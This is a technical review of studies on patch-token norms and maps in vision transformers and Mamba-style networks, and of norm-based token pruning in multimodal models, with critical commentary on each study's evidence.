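The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the smoothed value is 2, the stability score is about 20 when the original value is 2.1, but only 2 when it is 3. For each entry, the method averages the original values of the $K$ patches with the highest scores. This assumes that object patches vary less from entry to entry than background patches do.

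It's hard to see why this should hold for an ordinary ViT. The order of the entries is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging the weights to match gives the same network. Training with the filter in place could make the order meaningful. The formula also favours large positive values, so the method partly resembles max pooling, which takes the largest value of each entry over all patches.

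Point-in-Box rose from 42.7 to 55.1 in the supervised ViT, from 39.8 to 50.1 in CLIP and from 44.5 to 69.7 in DINO. (The paper gives DINO's original score as 45.3 in one table and 44.5 in another.) DINO's new score is close to that of its ResNet counterpart, while the supervised ViT's is still 13 points below that of its own. With patch scores alone, the modified DINO found the object in 64.4% of the VOC 2007 images, compared with 61.9% for LOST on the original DINO.

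On VOC, segmentation with text labels improved from 49.0 to 75.0 for the base-sized CLIP and from 17.1 to 72.4 for the large one. Both models were trained further from public weights, which could account for part of the improvement. An ablation on a base-sized OpenCLIP model is more informative because it changes only the pooling.

| How the model forms its summary | ImageNet accuracy | VOC segmentation |
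|---|---|---|
| Attention | 55.8% | 10.7 |
| Average of all 196 patches | 55.3% | 13.5 |
| Max pooling | 53.1% | 71.9 |
| Most stable patch for each entry | 53.5% | 72.7 |
| 98 most stable patches for each entry | 56.2% | 75.9 |

Max pooling alone brings most of the improvement. The stability score adds a few points and, with 98 patches, restores the accuracy that max pooling loses. Averaging all the patches barely helps, even though it makes the loss depend directly on every final patch token, so the improvement must come from selecting patches. This is good evidence that how a model builds its summary affects whether its patch tokens match the objects. It is weaker evidence for lazy aggregation, because selecting patches could fix the mismatch whatever caused it.

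### High norms as a late symptom

High patch scores and high norms often coincide, and LaSt-ViT also removes the high-norm outliers. Shi and colleagues infer that the outliers are a late symptom of lazy aggregation that appears only in larger models. They suggest that the mismatch makes gradient updates uneven, which reinforces certain activations over time, but they did not test this.

The paper's explanation for DINO's lack of outliers, that training on small crops provides some local supervision, is doubtful. DINOv2 was also trained on small crops, and its three largest sizes do have outliers. Small crops didn't give DINO a good Point-in-Box score either.

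In a DeiT model trained with the new pooling, object and background patches had consistently different norms, but which of the two had the higher norms varied from image to image. The AUC of such a model could therefore be near 1 for one image and near 0 for another, and the average over many images could be an uninformative 0.5. A heatmap of the norms would outline the object in each image without showing which side of the outline the object was on.

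### Reading patch tokens with the classification head

Shi and colleagues treat a best match outside the object as a defect to repair. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer and colleagues ask whether there was any reason to expect patch tokens to match the object.

They apply the classification head to every patch token and use the correct class's logit as the patch's score. For image-text models, the score is the cosine between the projected patch token and the embedding of a sentence such as "a photo of a dog". $S_{\mathrm{obj}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{bg}}$ are the average scores of the object and background patches, respectively. An image is aligned if $S_{\mathrm{obj}}>S_{\mathrm{bg}}$. A model is aligned if at least two thirds of its images are aligned, inverted if fewer than one third are, and unexplainable otherwise.

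The table shows a selection of their results on PartImageNet++, a dataset of ImageNet photographs with object masks.

| Model | Aligned images |
|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on ImageNet-1k | 98.7% |
| ViT-B, trained with sharpness-aware minimization | 6.4% |
| DeiT-B | 92.2% |
| DeiT-S | 1.4% |
| DINOv2-G, without and with registers | 75.6%, 96.8% |
| DINOv2-L, without and with registers | 63.5%, 41.1% |
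| CLIP-B | 2.0% |

Most classifiers were aligned, but every image-text model was inverted. Training with sharpness-aware minimization, an optimisation method that favours flat regions of the loss, reversed the map of an otherwise ordinary ViT. Inverted classifiers can still be accurate, as DeiT-S classified 90.6% of the same images correctly. Registers had no consistent effect, since they made DINOv2-G more aligned and DINOv2-L less so.

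Even within one model, the map can depend on what the image shows. In the last layer of DINOv2-L, images of animals fell in the unexplainable range, while images of other things were aligned.

When logits are negative, token length alone could cause an inversion, because a longer object token would make a negative score more negative. Schaffer and colleagues tested this by replacing the logits with cosines in four inverted classifiers, and all four stayed inverted. The average norm of the object patches was also only 0.5% to 7% higher than that of the background. The inversion therefore comes from the tokens' direction rather than their length. The norms were measured after the final LayerNorm, so they provide almost no evidence about the norm map.

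The two studies' results for base-sized supervised ViTs seem to conflict. In the model that Shi and colleagues trained with DeiT's recipe, the best-matching patch fell inside the box in only 42.7% of images, whereas the public DeiT-B is aligned in 92.2%. Part of the explanation may be that one test uses a single patch and the other uses averages. The tests also compare the patches with different directions, since the head responds to the direction of one class, while the CLS token can contain other information too.

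### One optimal classifier, three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues prove that training for accuracy alone can't guarantee an aligned map. Their toy transformer has one attention layer and receives an image with $N$ patches, one of which contains the object. The background is random noise that carries no information about the class.

Let $e_n$ be the evidence for the correct class in patch $n$, and $v=\sum_n e_n$. Attention adds $\alpha v$ to the class entry of every token, where $\alpha$ is a fixed number in the weights. A patch token also keeps its own $e_n$, but the class token starts with no evidence of its own. The head divides by $\alpha$, takes the logarithm and adds a constant. Before the logarithm, the results are

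$$\text{class token: } v,\qquad\qquad \text{patch } n:\; v+\frac{e_n}{\alpha}$$

The class token gives the same, best possible answer for every permitted $\alpha$. Patches with more evidence get higher scores when $\alpha$ is positive and lower scores when $\alpha\le -1$. In the second case, attention reverses the sign of the evidence it passes on and the head reverses it back, so the patch's own copy counts as evidence against the class. When $\alpha$ is very large in either direction, the patch's own evidence barely affects its score and the map becomes flat.

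In an invented example with four patches, the object patch has evidence 6 for the correct class and each of the three background patches has evidence 1, so $v=9$. The cosines in the last two rows use the patch score of Shi and colleagues. For these cosines, the example also includes the toy's constant entry and a second class, for which every patch has evidence 1.

| | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=-1$ | $\alpha=100$ |
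|---|---|---|---|
| Class token, read by the head | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Object patch, read by the head | 15 | 3 | 9.06 |
| Background patch, read by the head | 10 | 8 | 9.01 |
| Object patch, cosine with the class token | 0.979 | 0.887 | 1.000 |
| Background patch, cosine with the class token | 0.998 | 0.997 | 1.000 |

At $\alpha=1$ the head gives the object the highest score, but the background patches match the class token best. Attention adds the same sum to every token, and the background patches' own vectors are too small to change its direction much. A ViT could therefore pass the test of Schaffer and colleagues but fail Point-in-Box.

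The toy model would also behave much like the real ViT in the masking test. Its best-matching patches contain only noise, so masking them does no harm and might even help, while masking the worst-matching patch removes the object. Class information spreads into the background tokens, but the class token never takes it from them. So neither a low Point-in-Box score nor the masking result is enough to show that a network uses the background as a shortcut.

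The toy model has no positions and only one layer, and Schaffer and colleagues say that it can't predict which kind of map a real model will have. They also trained small 12-layer ViTs on synthetic images, each with an object in a field of noise. Classifiers tended to become aligned when the noise was strong compared with the object, and inverted when it was weak. But in one image-text configuration, three runs that differed only in random seed produced an aligned, an inverted and an unexplainable model, so a single run with larger patches or shorter attention is weak evidence that either change affects the kind of map.

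Ghiasi and colleagues could read the correct class from most single patch tokens of the final layer, which is independent evidence that class information spreads in real classifiers. It is not yet known whether the CLS token depends on the copies in the background. One way to find out would be to swap in background tokens from an image of another class.

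## VMamba and MambaOut: magnitude compared with direction

The patch score uses a token's direction but not its length. *Norm or Direction?* examines both, and it directly compares the norm map with a map of what drives the classification, which is rare in work on transformers. It studies VMamba and MambaOut, which have no attention or CLS token, so its results don't transfer directly to vision transformers. They are still relevant because of that comparison and because the highest norms in MambaOut lie on objects.

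### Two networks without attention

VMamba, by Liu, Tian and colleagues (2024), adapts Mamba, a language model that processes a sequence token by token while updating a running state. An image has no natural reading order, so VMamba scans the grid in four directions and merges the results. This selective scan gives each token information from distant parts of the image.

Yu and Wang (2024) asked in *MambaOut* whether image classification needs Mamba's scan. They removed the scan from the Mamba block and kept the rest, leaving a convolutional network that mixes nearby tokens with a 7 by 7 filter.

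Both networks merge tokens in stages, as Swin and PVT do, and classify the image from an average over the final grid. For a 224-pixel image that grid has 49 tokens. *Norm or Direction?* uses the Tiny version of each network and measures almost the same ImageNet accuracy for both, 81.3% for VMamba and 81.5% for MambaOut. (Liu and colleagues report 82.6% for VMamba-T. That discrepancy is larger than several of the differences between the two networks below.)

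### How Grad-CAM makes its map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted a heatmap of the regions that raise a network's score for a chosen class. Let $y^c$ be the score for class $c$ and $A^k_{ij}$ the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$. Grad-CAM computes how strongly the score responds to each activation, then averages over the $Z$ positions to get one weight per channel:

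$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

The map $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to zero because they probably belong to other classes. *Norm or Direction?* computes the map for the class the network predicts, so for a misclassified image the map shows evidence for the wrong class.

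A Grad-CAM map is only a rough guide to the object's outline. Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes from the maps of VGG-16 on ImageNet. The network got the class right in 69.6% of the images, and both the class and the box were right in 43.5%. The box was therefore right in about 62% of the correctly classified images.

The norm also affects Grad-CAM. Write $x_j$ for the token at position $j$ and $\alpha$ for the vector of channel weights. The value of the map at that position is

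$$L_j=\max\big(0,\;\|\alpha\|\,\|x_j\|\cos\theta_j\big)$$

where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two vectors. With the weights held fixed, a token twice as long gets twice the value, so some agreement between the norm map and Grad-CAM is built in. Disagreement is more informative. A long token can be dark in Grad-CAM only if its direction does little for the class or counts against it.

### Where the high norms lie

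In MambaOut, the high-norm tokens and the Grad-CAM map are both concentrated on the foreground object. In VMamba, the high norms often fall on the background while Grad-CAM stays on the object. Both observations come from example heatmaps. *Norm or Direction?* does not score the norm maps against object masks, so it's unclear how often the highest norm falls on the object in either model.

VMamba's background norms also look different from the outliers in DINOv2-G, which form a distinct group. VMamba's norms have a smooth distribution with a single peak, so no cutoff would separate ordinary tokens from unusual ones.

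The Mamba design doesn't guarantee this smoothness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mamba®*, found extreme outliers on the background in an earlier network, Vision Mamba, even at its smallest size. The outliers' average norm exceeded 4,000 by layer 23, while norms in shallow layers were below 100. In the base-sized model, averaging only the 5% of tokens with the highest norms gave an ImageNet accuracy of 81.0%, nearly the same as averaging all tokens (81.1%). Averaging all but the top 20% gave 79.3%. The high-norm background tokens evidently contain class information, although the lower-norm tokens classify almost as well.

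### Why length counts in one classifier and not in the other

*Norm or Direction?* describes both networks as averaging their final tokens before the classifier. Their public code differs in one detail that could account for much of the contrast. MambaOut averages the tokens and then applies LayerNorm to the average, whereas VMamba applies LayerNorm to every token and then averages. With $h$ for the rest of the classifier and $N$ for the number of tokens:

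$$\text{MambaOut: } h\Big(\mathrm{LN}\big(\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_j x_j\big)\Big),\qquad \text{VMamba: } h\Big(\tfrac1N\textstyle\sum_j\mathrm{LN}(x_j)\Big)$$

The table uses an invented image with one object token and three background tokens. It gives the object token's share of the summed L2 norms that enter the average, treating LayerNorm as making all tokens equal in norm.

| Length of the object token | Length of each background token | Average first | LayerNorm first |
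|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 60 | 10% | 25% |

When averaging comes first, as in older convolutional classifiers, longer object tokens give the object more influence on the class score, so lengthening them can reduce the training loss. When LayerNorm comes first, the final length has no effect on the class score, so background tokens can have high norms without hurting classification. This doesn't explain why the norms are higher on the background in VMamba.

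This LayerNorm also makes Grad-CAM less reliable for VMamba if the maps use the tokens from before it. LayerNorm divides a high-norm token by a larger number, so a small change to the token has less effect on the score. The channel weights then come mostly from the gradients of low-norm tokens, and the map is less informative about high-norm ones.

Another experiment provides a partial check. It replaces a single final token $x_i$ with the average token $\bar x$ of the same image and measures how far the class score $f_c$ falls:

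$$e_i=f_c(X)-f_c\big(X^{(i\leftarrow\bar x)}\big)$$

Replacing a token with the average token lowered the score across broad regions of the object in VMamba, and in a few places on the object in MambaOut. The VMamba result supports the Grad-CAM maps, since the model's predictions appear to depend on the object even though its norms are high elsewhere. However, using the average as the replacement favours this result. High-norm background tokens pull VMamba's average towards themselves, so swapping a background token for the average may change little.

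The study links VMamba's broader support to its performance on larger images. But after further training at 768 pixels, VMamba reached 83.4% and MambaOut 83.3%, a gap too small to base an explanation on.

### Reading the class from high-norm tokens

If high norms mark the tokens that matter for classification, those tokens should identify the class better than others. *Norm or Direction?* ranked the 49 tokens of each image by norm and passed each token in the top 5%, 10% or 20% (about three, five or ten tokens) separately through the trained classifier. MambaOut's accuracy was highest for the top 5% and fell as lower-ranked tokens were included. VMamba's accuracy rose, so its highest-norm tokens were worse at identifying the class than those ranked just below them.

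A classifier trained on averages may not suit single tokens, so the study also trained linear probes on the selected tokens. It used ten ImageNet images per class and ridge regression, which penalises large weights:

$$W^*=\arg\min_W\;\|XW-Y\|_F^2+\lambda\|W\|_F^2$$

Each row of $X$ is a token, $Y$ contains $+1$ for the correct class and $-1$ for the others, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. MambaOut again did best with the fewest tokens. A probe on the top 20% gets about three times as many training tokens as one on the top 5%, so a shortage of data can't explain the top-20% probe's lower accuracy. VMamba's results varied little with the share of tokens, which suggests that its class information is spread more evenly over the image.

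These results are good evidence that MambaOut's norm is related to how informative a token is, and they don't rely on Grad-CAM. However, they cover only the top 20% of tokens. For VMamba in particular, it would be useful to know how well the tokens with the smallest norms do.

### Scaling every token to unit length

The study then removed the norm by dividing each final token by its own norm. It passed all the tokens to the trained classifier one at a time and averaged the accuracy.

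| | VMamba | MambaOut |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 52.5% | 31.5% |
| Best single token | 71.2% | – |

In VMamba, the direction of a single token is enough to pick the right class out of 1,000 more than half of the time, averaged over tokens on the object and on the background. It is therefore fairly clear that VMamba's class information lies in the token directions and is available across much of the grid, whatever the norm map looks like.

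*Norm or Direction?* concludes that MambaOut relies more on magnitude. But a norm is one number and can't by itself distinguish a rabbit from 999 other classes, so MambaOut must also encode the class in the directions. The norm determines how much each direction counts when the network averages the tokens. Testing single tokens removes both the norm and the averaging. The low score of 31.5% could simply mean that MambaOut's background tokens contain little about the object.

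How much the scaling contributed depends on whether the test included the classifier's LayerNorm. If it did, dividing a token by its norm changed almost nothing in either network, because LayerNorm removes the length anyway. The 21-point difference would then come from the directions of the two networks' tokens, and MambaOut would have scored about 31.5% without any scaling.

If the test skipped the LayerNorm, the classifier received vectors of length 1 after being trained on much longer ones. MambaOut-T's final tokens have 576 entries, so their length after LayerNorm is usually about $\sqrt{576}=24$. Its classifier has two layers with a nonlinear step between them, so this change of scale can easily disrupt its output. VMamba's classifier is a single linear layer, where a shorter input only makes the constant terms relatively more important. Part of MambaOut's low score would then come from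 the unfamiliar scale. Multiplying every unit vector by 24 would avoid this problem while keeping the lengths equal.

### Removing the scan and changing the labels

The selective scan, which distinguishes VMamba from MambaOut, can't be the only cause of VMamba's high background norms. *Norm or Direction?* removed the scan from VMamba and retrained the network, and the high norms still appeared on the background. The study attributes the pattern to the structure of VMamba's blocks but could not identify which component is responsible.

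The position of the final LayerNorm is another possible explanation. It probably stayed the same when the scan was removed, which would fit the result, but nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A test could train VMamba with averaging before LayerNorm, and MambaOut with averaging after it, to see whether the high norms change places.

The training labels could also matter. A classifier learns from one label per image, so its loss sets no specific target for background positions. Segmentation has a label for every position, so the network must also predict the background. *Norm or Direction?* used CKA to compare each network before and after training on segmentation. VMamba's early stages changed little and its final stage changed a lot, while MambaOut's representations stayed similar at every stage. VMamba's final tokens also became more closely tied to their own positions in the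 image.

The table shows the mean overlap with the true segments.

| Test | VMamba | MambaOut |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, only the segmentation head trained | 40.2 | 40.7 |
| ADE20K, whole network trained | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| ADE20K, whole network trained, tokens scaled to equal length | 47.5 | 41.5 |
| VOC 2012, whole network trained | 81.6 | 79.2 |

The study argues that MambaOut's foreground norms help a new segmentation head when the rest of the network is frozen, and that VMamba's directions adapt better when the whole network can be trained. The two models differ by less than a point in each of the first two rows, in opposite directions, which is weak evidence without repeated runs. The difference is larger in the third row, where removing the norms lowered MambaOut's score by 5.6 points and VMamba's by 0.4, so MambaOut's segmentation head depends on token norms much more than VMamba's does.

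None of this shows that training on segmentation labels moves VMamba's high norms onto objects. The comparison before and after training measures how similar the representations are, and a network can change its tokens' directions without changing which tokens have the highest norms. *Norm or Direction?* suggests only that high norms on the background matter less once the background has its own labels.

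### What carries over to vision transformers

VMamba's norms have no separate outliers, yet they still tend to be high in the wrong places. This could also be true of models such as DINOv2-B, whose final norms form one narrow group. The absence of outliers removes one reason to distrust a norm map, but it can't replace a comparison with object masks.

MambaOut's result is weak evidence that patch-token norms show where the salient objects are in an ordinary vision transformer. MambaOut is a convolutional network that averages its tokens without first rescaling them, whereas a classifier that uses the CLS token receives patch information through attention, after LayerNorm. A transformer that averaged its patch tokens before the last LayerNorm would be a closer match. Its object tokens could gain influence by having larger norms, though whether they did would depend on training.

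The explanations for outliers in transformers don't apply to VMamba. It has no attention weights that must add up to one, so its background tokens can't be receiving surplus attention. High norms on background tokens evidently have more than one cause.

The unit-length test is of limited use for transformers that apply LayerNorm before their classifier, because the scaling doesn't change the result. Replacing tokens one at a time works in any model whose classifier averages the patches. If the classifier uses only the CLS token, the replacement has to happen before the last attention block, because later changes to the patch tokens can't affect the output.

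## Using the norm to decide which tokens to keep

Token pruning in multimodal models is a practical test of whether the norm indicates importance. A chatbot that accepts pictures passes hundreds or thousands of image tokens to its language model, where the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. Pruning methods reduce this computation by discarding some image tokens. If a method ranks tokens by norm and the norm is a poor guide to importance, accuracy should drop.

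The norm is an attractive way to choose which tokens to keep because it takes almost no computation and requires only the tokens themselves. Ranking tokens by attention requires the attention weights, which FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation of attention, doesn't make available.

### Why the object's own patches are not enough

Accuracy after pruning is an imperfect measure of whether a method kept the right tokens. *Bifocal* reports that even random selection preserves most of a chatbot's accuracy on general questions about images. Drawing a box around a described object is much harder. When three pruning methods each kept a third of LLaVA-1.5's image tokens, the model retained 94% to 98% of its general performance but only 10% to 14% of its performance at locating objects.

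Using a map of the object to decide which tokens to prune would work poorly for this task, even if the map were perfect. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5 drew a correct box on one of the test sets.

| Image tokens kept | Correct boxes |
|---|---|
| All 576 | 64.5% |
| 144 on the object | 39.1% |
| 80 on the object, 64 at random places | 54.5% |
| 80 on the object, 64 spread evenly, each holding the same average of the image | 56.6% |
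| 80 on the object, 64 spread evenly, each averaging its own region | 63.0% |

The 64 extra tokens in the fourth row are identical in content, yet they raise accuracy by 17.5 points, apparently because their positions help the language model work out the layout of the image. A token can therefore be worth keeping even if it shows nothing of the object, so good accuracy after pruning by norm would not prove that high norms mark objects.

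### Keeping the high norms in pictures of tables

*TabFlash* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that answers questions about pictures of tables. In norm maps of the image encoder's output, high norms fell on the printed content and low norms on the empty background. The method discards the 30% of tokens with the lowest norms and passes the rest to the language model.

This rule suits tables because much of the page is blank, so the model can do without many patches, and because the rule doesn't depend on which token has the highest norm. If ten of an image's 1,000 tokens are high-norm outliers on a blank margin, the method still keeps 700 tokens and wastes only ten of them. It needs most blank patches to rank below most printed ones, which is what the AUC measures, so it can succeed even if the norm map fails the top-patch test.

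Pruning alone hurt performance considerably, so Kim and colleagues trained the model to work with pruned tokens. One training loss rewards correct answers from the retained tokens. The other trains the model to give as uninformative an output as possible when it receives only the discarded tokens, which discourages the encoder from storing information in those tokens. The table gives the average score on seven benchmarks for the smaller version of the model.

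| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 50.3 |
| Pruning with both losses | 48.4 |
| Pruning without the loss on discarded tokens | 47.3 |
| Pruning without the loss on retained tokens | 37.2 |

The paper treats the last row as the result of simply discarding the tokens. The 13-point drop could mean that the low-norm tokens contained necessary information, or that the language model had not learned to handle images with missing tokens. Either way, the good result in the second row came from an encoder that had adapted to the rule, so it is weaker evidence about the norms of an encoder that has not.

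Kim and colleagues also gave the language model only the discarded tokens. Without the loss that suppresses information in those tokens, the model averaged 13.5, compared with 47.3 with the retained tokens. More than half of the 13.5 comes from one multiple-choice benchmark on general knowledge, where a model can score well by guessing or by already knowing the answer. On the other six benchmarks, the model averaged 7.4 with the discarded tokens and 46.2 with the retained ones. This suggests that the low-norm tokens contain little of what the questions require, although there are also fewer than half as many of them as retained tokens, and the training had already favoured the retained tokens.

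The cost of pruning rises with the share of tokens discarded:

| Tokens discarded | Average score | HiTab | TABMWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.3 | 45.1 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 49.4 | 42.8 | 88.4 |
| 30% | 48.4 | 40.9 | 88.5 |
| 50% | 44.0 | 31.8 | 86.0 |

At 30%, the language model needs 31% less computation. But the effect on scores varies widely between benchmarks. At 50%, the score on HiTab, which uses tables with nested headings, falls by almost a third, while the score on TABMWP, a set of maths problems, falls very little. This may be because fuller tables have less blank space to discard, but the paper doesn't test this.

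These ablations never discard the same number of tokens at random or by attention, so they don't show whether the norm is a better way to choose tokens. TabFlash's overall lead over its starting model, 60.5 to 57.5 for the larger version, doesn't show this either, because the method also feeds the question into the image encoder. In the smaller version, the score was already well above the starting model's before any pruning.

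CoIn, another pruning method, also favours high norms. According to *Bifocal*, CoIn decides which tokens to keep by combining each token's norm, used as a measure of visual saliency, with a score for how closely the token matches the question.

Outliers could make the norm nearly irrelevant in such a combination. If the method scales norms from 0 to 1, the object patches in the earlier invented 16-patch map get only 0.07, while the outlier gets 1. Apart from the outlier, the method would then keep or drop tokens almost entirely by how well they match the question. Good accuracy from the combined score would therefore be weak evidence that the norm helps, unless accuracy fell when the norm was left out.

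### Removing the highest norms

*SinkPruner* applies the opposite rule to photographs. It averages the 1% of tokens with the highest norms into a single token. In LLaVA-1.5, that means six of the 576 image tokens. It then selects from the remaining tokens by attention and by how much they differ from one another, and prunes further inside the language model based on the question.

The argument that these tokens are redundant is based on three properties reported in other studies, which SinkPruner confirms in LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder. The tokens come from patches that resemble their neighbours, they are nearly identical to one another, and they receive the most attention from the CLS token. A method that ranks tokens by attention will therefore keep all of them. Six near-copies would make up 9% of the kept tokens if the method keeps 64, and 19% if it keeps 32.

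SinkPruner retains 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5's performance on seven benchmarks with 64 tokens, and 91.2% with 32. The ablations show how much the norm rule contributes to these results.

| Treatment of the high-norm tokens | MME | MMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Left among the candidates | 1705.6 | 59.9 |
| Deleted | 1737.0 | 60.2 |
| Averaged into one token | 1754.1 | 61.6 |

Both benchmarks contain general questions about images. On MMBench, deleting the high-norm tokens raises the score by only 0.3 points, and keeping their average adds another 1.4. If the difference is real, these tokens are redundant copies of something useful, and the model benefits from keeping one. But the differences are close to the noise. Moving one of the later pruning steps by a single layer changed the MME score by up to 35 points, and the main results list 62.8 on MMBench for what appears to be the same setting as the last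 row.

A test on VisionZip, which keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the CLS token, is somewhat more convincing. Removing the high-norm tokens before this selection improved VisionZip's relative performance by 0.9 to 2.6 points on two benchmarks, with the same number of tokens retained.

The rule works only for tokens with extremely high norms, since a norm somewhat above average doesn't show that a token is redundant. In a separate test, SinkPruner used an absolute cutoff instead of the top 1%. Scores hardly changed for cutoffs between 45 and 90, but at 30 the score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, fell from about 78 to 10.7. Most ordinary tokens in this encoder have norms below 60, so the lowest cutoff probably merged a large part of the picture into one token.

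SinkPruner also did well on Qwen2.5-VL, where it retained 91.8% of the performance with 11% of the tokens. This is little evidence about outliers, because Fan and colleagues found no image-independent cluster of tokens in that model, and SinkPruner doesn't report the model's norm distribution, so the top 1% may be ordinary tokens. Merging one token in a hundred would do little harm in any case, and SinkPruner's other steps could explain the result.

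### When the encoder still needs its outliers

SinkPruner removes tokens after the image encoder has finished. *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token* (Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues, 2026) shows that removing them earlier, partway through an image classifier, can severely degrade performance.

Their method keeps about 10% of the patch tokens, in randomly placed square regions, and runs the remaining layers on those alone. It repeats this 1,000 times for each image. The impact of patch $i$ is the difference

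$$\Delta_i=\mathbb E[p\mid i\text{ kept}]-\mathbb E[p\mid i\text{ removed}]$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class that the unpruned model predicted. Stability is the percentage of trials in which the prediction stays the same.

They also measure how much of the impact lies outside the object's bounding box. If $q_i$ is the patch's share of all positive impact, $N$ the number of patches and $G$ the set of patches inside the box, the off-box mass is

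$$m=\frac{\sum_{i\notin G}q_i}{(N-|G|)/N}$$

A value of 1 is what a uniform map would give, and lower values mean that the impact is concentrated on the object.

Seven of the eight models tested have a CLS token or registers, which pruning never removes. SigLIP 2 has neither, and its high-norm tokens form among the patches from about layer 6. The table compares the base-size versions of SigLIP 2 and DINOv3.

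| Model and change | Stability, pruned at layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Off-box mass, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.6% | 8.7% | 38.8% | 0.99 |
| Five highest norms always kept | 10.6% | 36.6% | 66.0% | 0.36 |
| Five random patches always kept | 0.7% | 11.7% | 43.5% | 1.02 |
| High norms moved to a test-time register | 0.7% | 30.9% | 65.9% | 0.40 |
| Empty register added | 0.6% | 8.7% | 39.3% | 0.98 |
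| DINOv3 | 45.2% | 49.4% | 55.2% | 0.30 |
| CLS token and registers removed | 0.3% | 3.9% | 36.0% | 0.41 |

At layer 6, keeping five high-norm patches out of SigLIP 2's 441 raises stability from 8.7% to 36.6%, while keeping five random patches does not have the same effect. These high-norm tokens lie mostly on the background. Once they are protected from pruning, the other patches with the most impact are those on the object. The high-norm tokens therefore matter a great deal to the computation, even though they don't show anything important in the image. The object patches matter too, but only when the high-norm tokens are present.

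The classifier uses the average of the retained patches, so the protected tokens could help by adding information directly to that average rather than through attention in later layers. But the test-time register brings most of the same improvement even though it should not enter the average, since it isn't a patch. This makes the direct effect less likely to be the full explanation.

The result at layer 3 is harder to explain. Only 3.1% of the five highest-norm tokens in SigLIP 2's final layer are among the top five at layer 3, compared with 80% at layer 6, so protecting the top five at layer 3 mostly protects other tokens. If an outlier forms after pruning, it is usually one of the protected tokens (92% of the time at layer 6), but outliers form in only 17% of the trials. Stability still rises from 0.6% to 10.6%, so something else may also contribute.

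Wyatt and colleagues recommend that pruning methods protect high-norm tokens, but they didn't test this with any existing method. Keeping a random tenth of the image is much harsher than careful pruning, and a method that ranks tokens by attention would probably keep the high-norm ones anyway. Only one of the models lacked both a CLS token and registers, so it's unclear how other such encoders would respond.

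### The norm as an explanation of a robot's actions

*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested token norms as a way to explain a model's actions, but did not use them for pruning. The model, π0.5, controls a robot from a written instruction and camera images, which a SigLIP encoder processes. The aim was to find out whether the model's actions depend on the robot arm and relevant objects or on irrelevant details such as wall colour and reflections.

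Their own measure, the Interventional Significance Score (ISS), blurs random parts of the image and records how much the predicted action changes. Parts whose blurring changes the action most get the highest scores. To summarise a map in one number, Zhang and colleagues define the nuisance mass ratio:

$$\mathrm{NMR}@k=\mathbb E\left[\frac{|H^{(k)}\cap\Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}|}{|H^{(k)}|}\right]$$

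$H^{(k)}$ is the set of highest-scoring tokens that together make up $k$% of the total score, and $\Omega_{\mathrm{nuis}}$ is the set of tokens on irrelevant parts of the scene. A ratio of 0.3 means that 30% of the selected tokens are irrelevant to the task.

With ISS and $k=10$, the ratio had a correlation of −0.77 with the robot's success rate, so the robot tended to fail at tasks in which its actions depended on irrelevant details. This was the strongest correlation among five values of $k$. Because the correlation covers both familiar and new tasks, part of it may reflect the difference between the two.

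The main results give the nuisance ratio only for ISS. The ratio would be very sensitive to outliers if it were applied to norms. In the invented 16-patch map from the start, the norms add up to 830, so the outlier of 300 exceeds 10% of the total by itself and is the only patch selected. Because it lies on the background, the ratio is 1. If its norm were 30, two object patches would be selected instead, and the ratio would be 0.

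Zhang and colleagues did include the norm in two other comparisons. In the first, they altered the texture or shape of irrelevant parts of the image, or added patches there, and checked whether each map changed more when the robot's action changed more. In the second, they added noise to irrelevant parts and measured how similar each map remained to the original.

| Map | Correlation with changes in action, for the three alterations | Similarity after noise | Change in action in the noise test |
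|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | 0.78, 0.64, 0.72 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| Attention | 0.64, 0.49, 0.56 | 0.959 | 0.002 |
| Token norm | 0.47, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.999 | 0.011 |

The norm has the weakest relation to the robot's actions in all three cases. ISS has a built-in advantage because it is calculated from changes in action, but attention also does better than the norm without that advantage.

The noise test is less informative. The norm map's near-perfect similarity could arise because norms are positive and often similar in size. Two unrelated maps with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 have a cosine similarity of 0.99. It is also unclear why the change in action differs between the rows, since the choice of map doesn't affect what the robot does.

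### How opposite rules can both work

TabFlash discards the 30% of an image's tokens with the lowest norms, and SinkPruner merges the 1% with the highest, so one method could do both. The two rules conflict only over the highest 1%, which TabFlash keeps. Keeping those tokens does little harm in TabFlash because they are a small share of the 70% it retains. They would be a much larger share if a method kept only the 32 tokens with the highest norms in LLaVA-1.5.

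Several other differences could contribute, and researchers have tested them to different degrees:

| Possible explanation | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Presence of outliers: the highest norms waste places only if they belong to redundant outliers | Tested in LLaVA-1.5, with small gains from removing them; not tested separately in Qwen2.5-VL |
| Layer: outliers matter while the encoder is running and become dispensable afterwards | Partly tested. Pruning SigLIP 2 does less damage at layer 9 than at layer 6, but nobody has compared pruning during and after encoding in the same model |
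| Encoder: a CLS token or registers can do the outliers' work | Tested by removing them from DINOv3 and adding a register to SigLIP 2 |
| Image type: norms separate print from blank paper better than objects from scenery | Not tested with the same encoder on both kinds of image |
| Training: a model can learn to put information into high-norm tokens | The ablations of TabFlash support this, though they don't measure how the norms change |

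The encoder row needs a qualification, because a CLS token doesn't guarantee that pruning the outliers early would be safe. LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder has a CLS token and still forms outliers among its patches.

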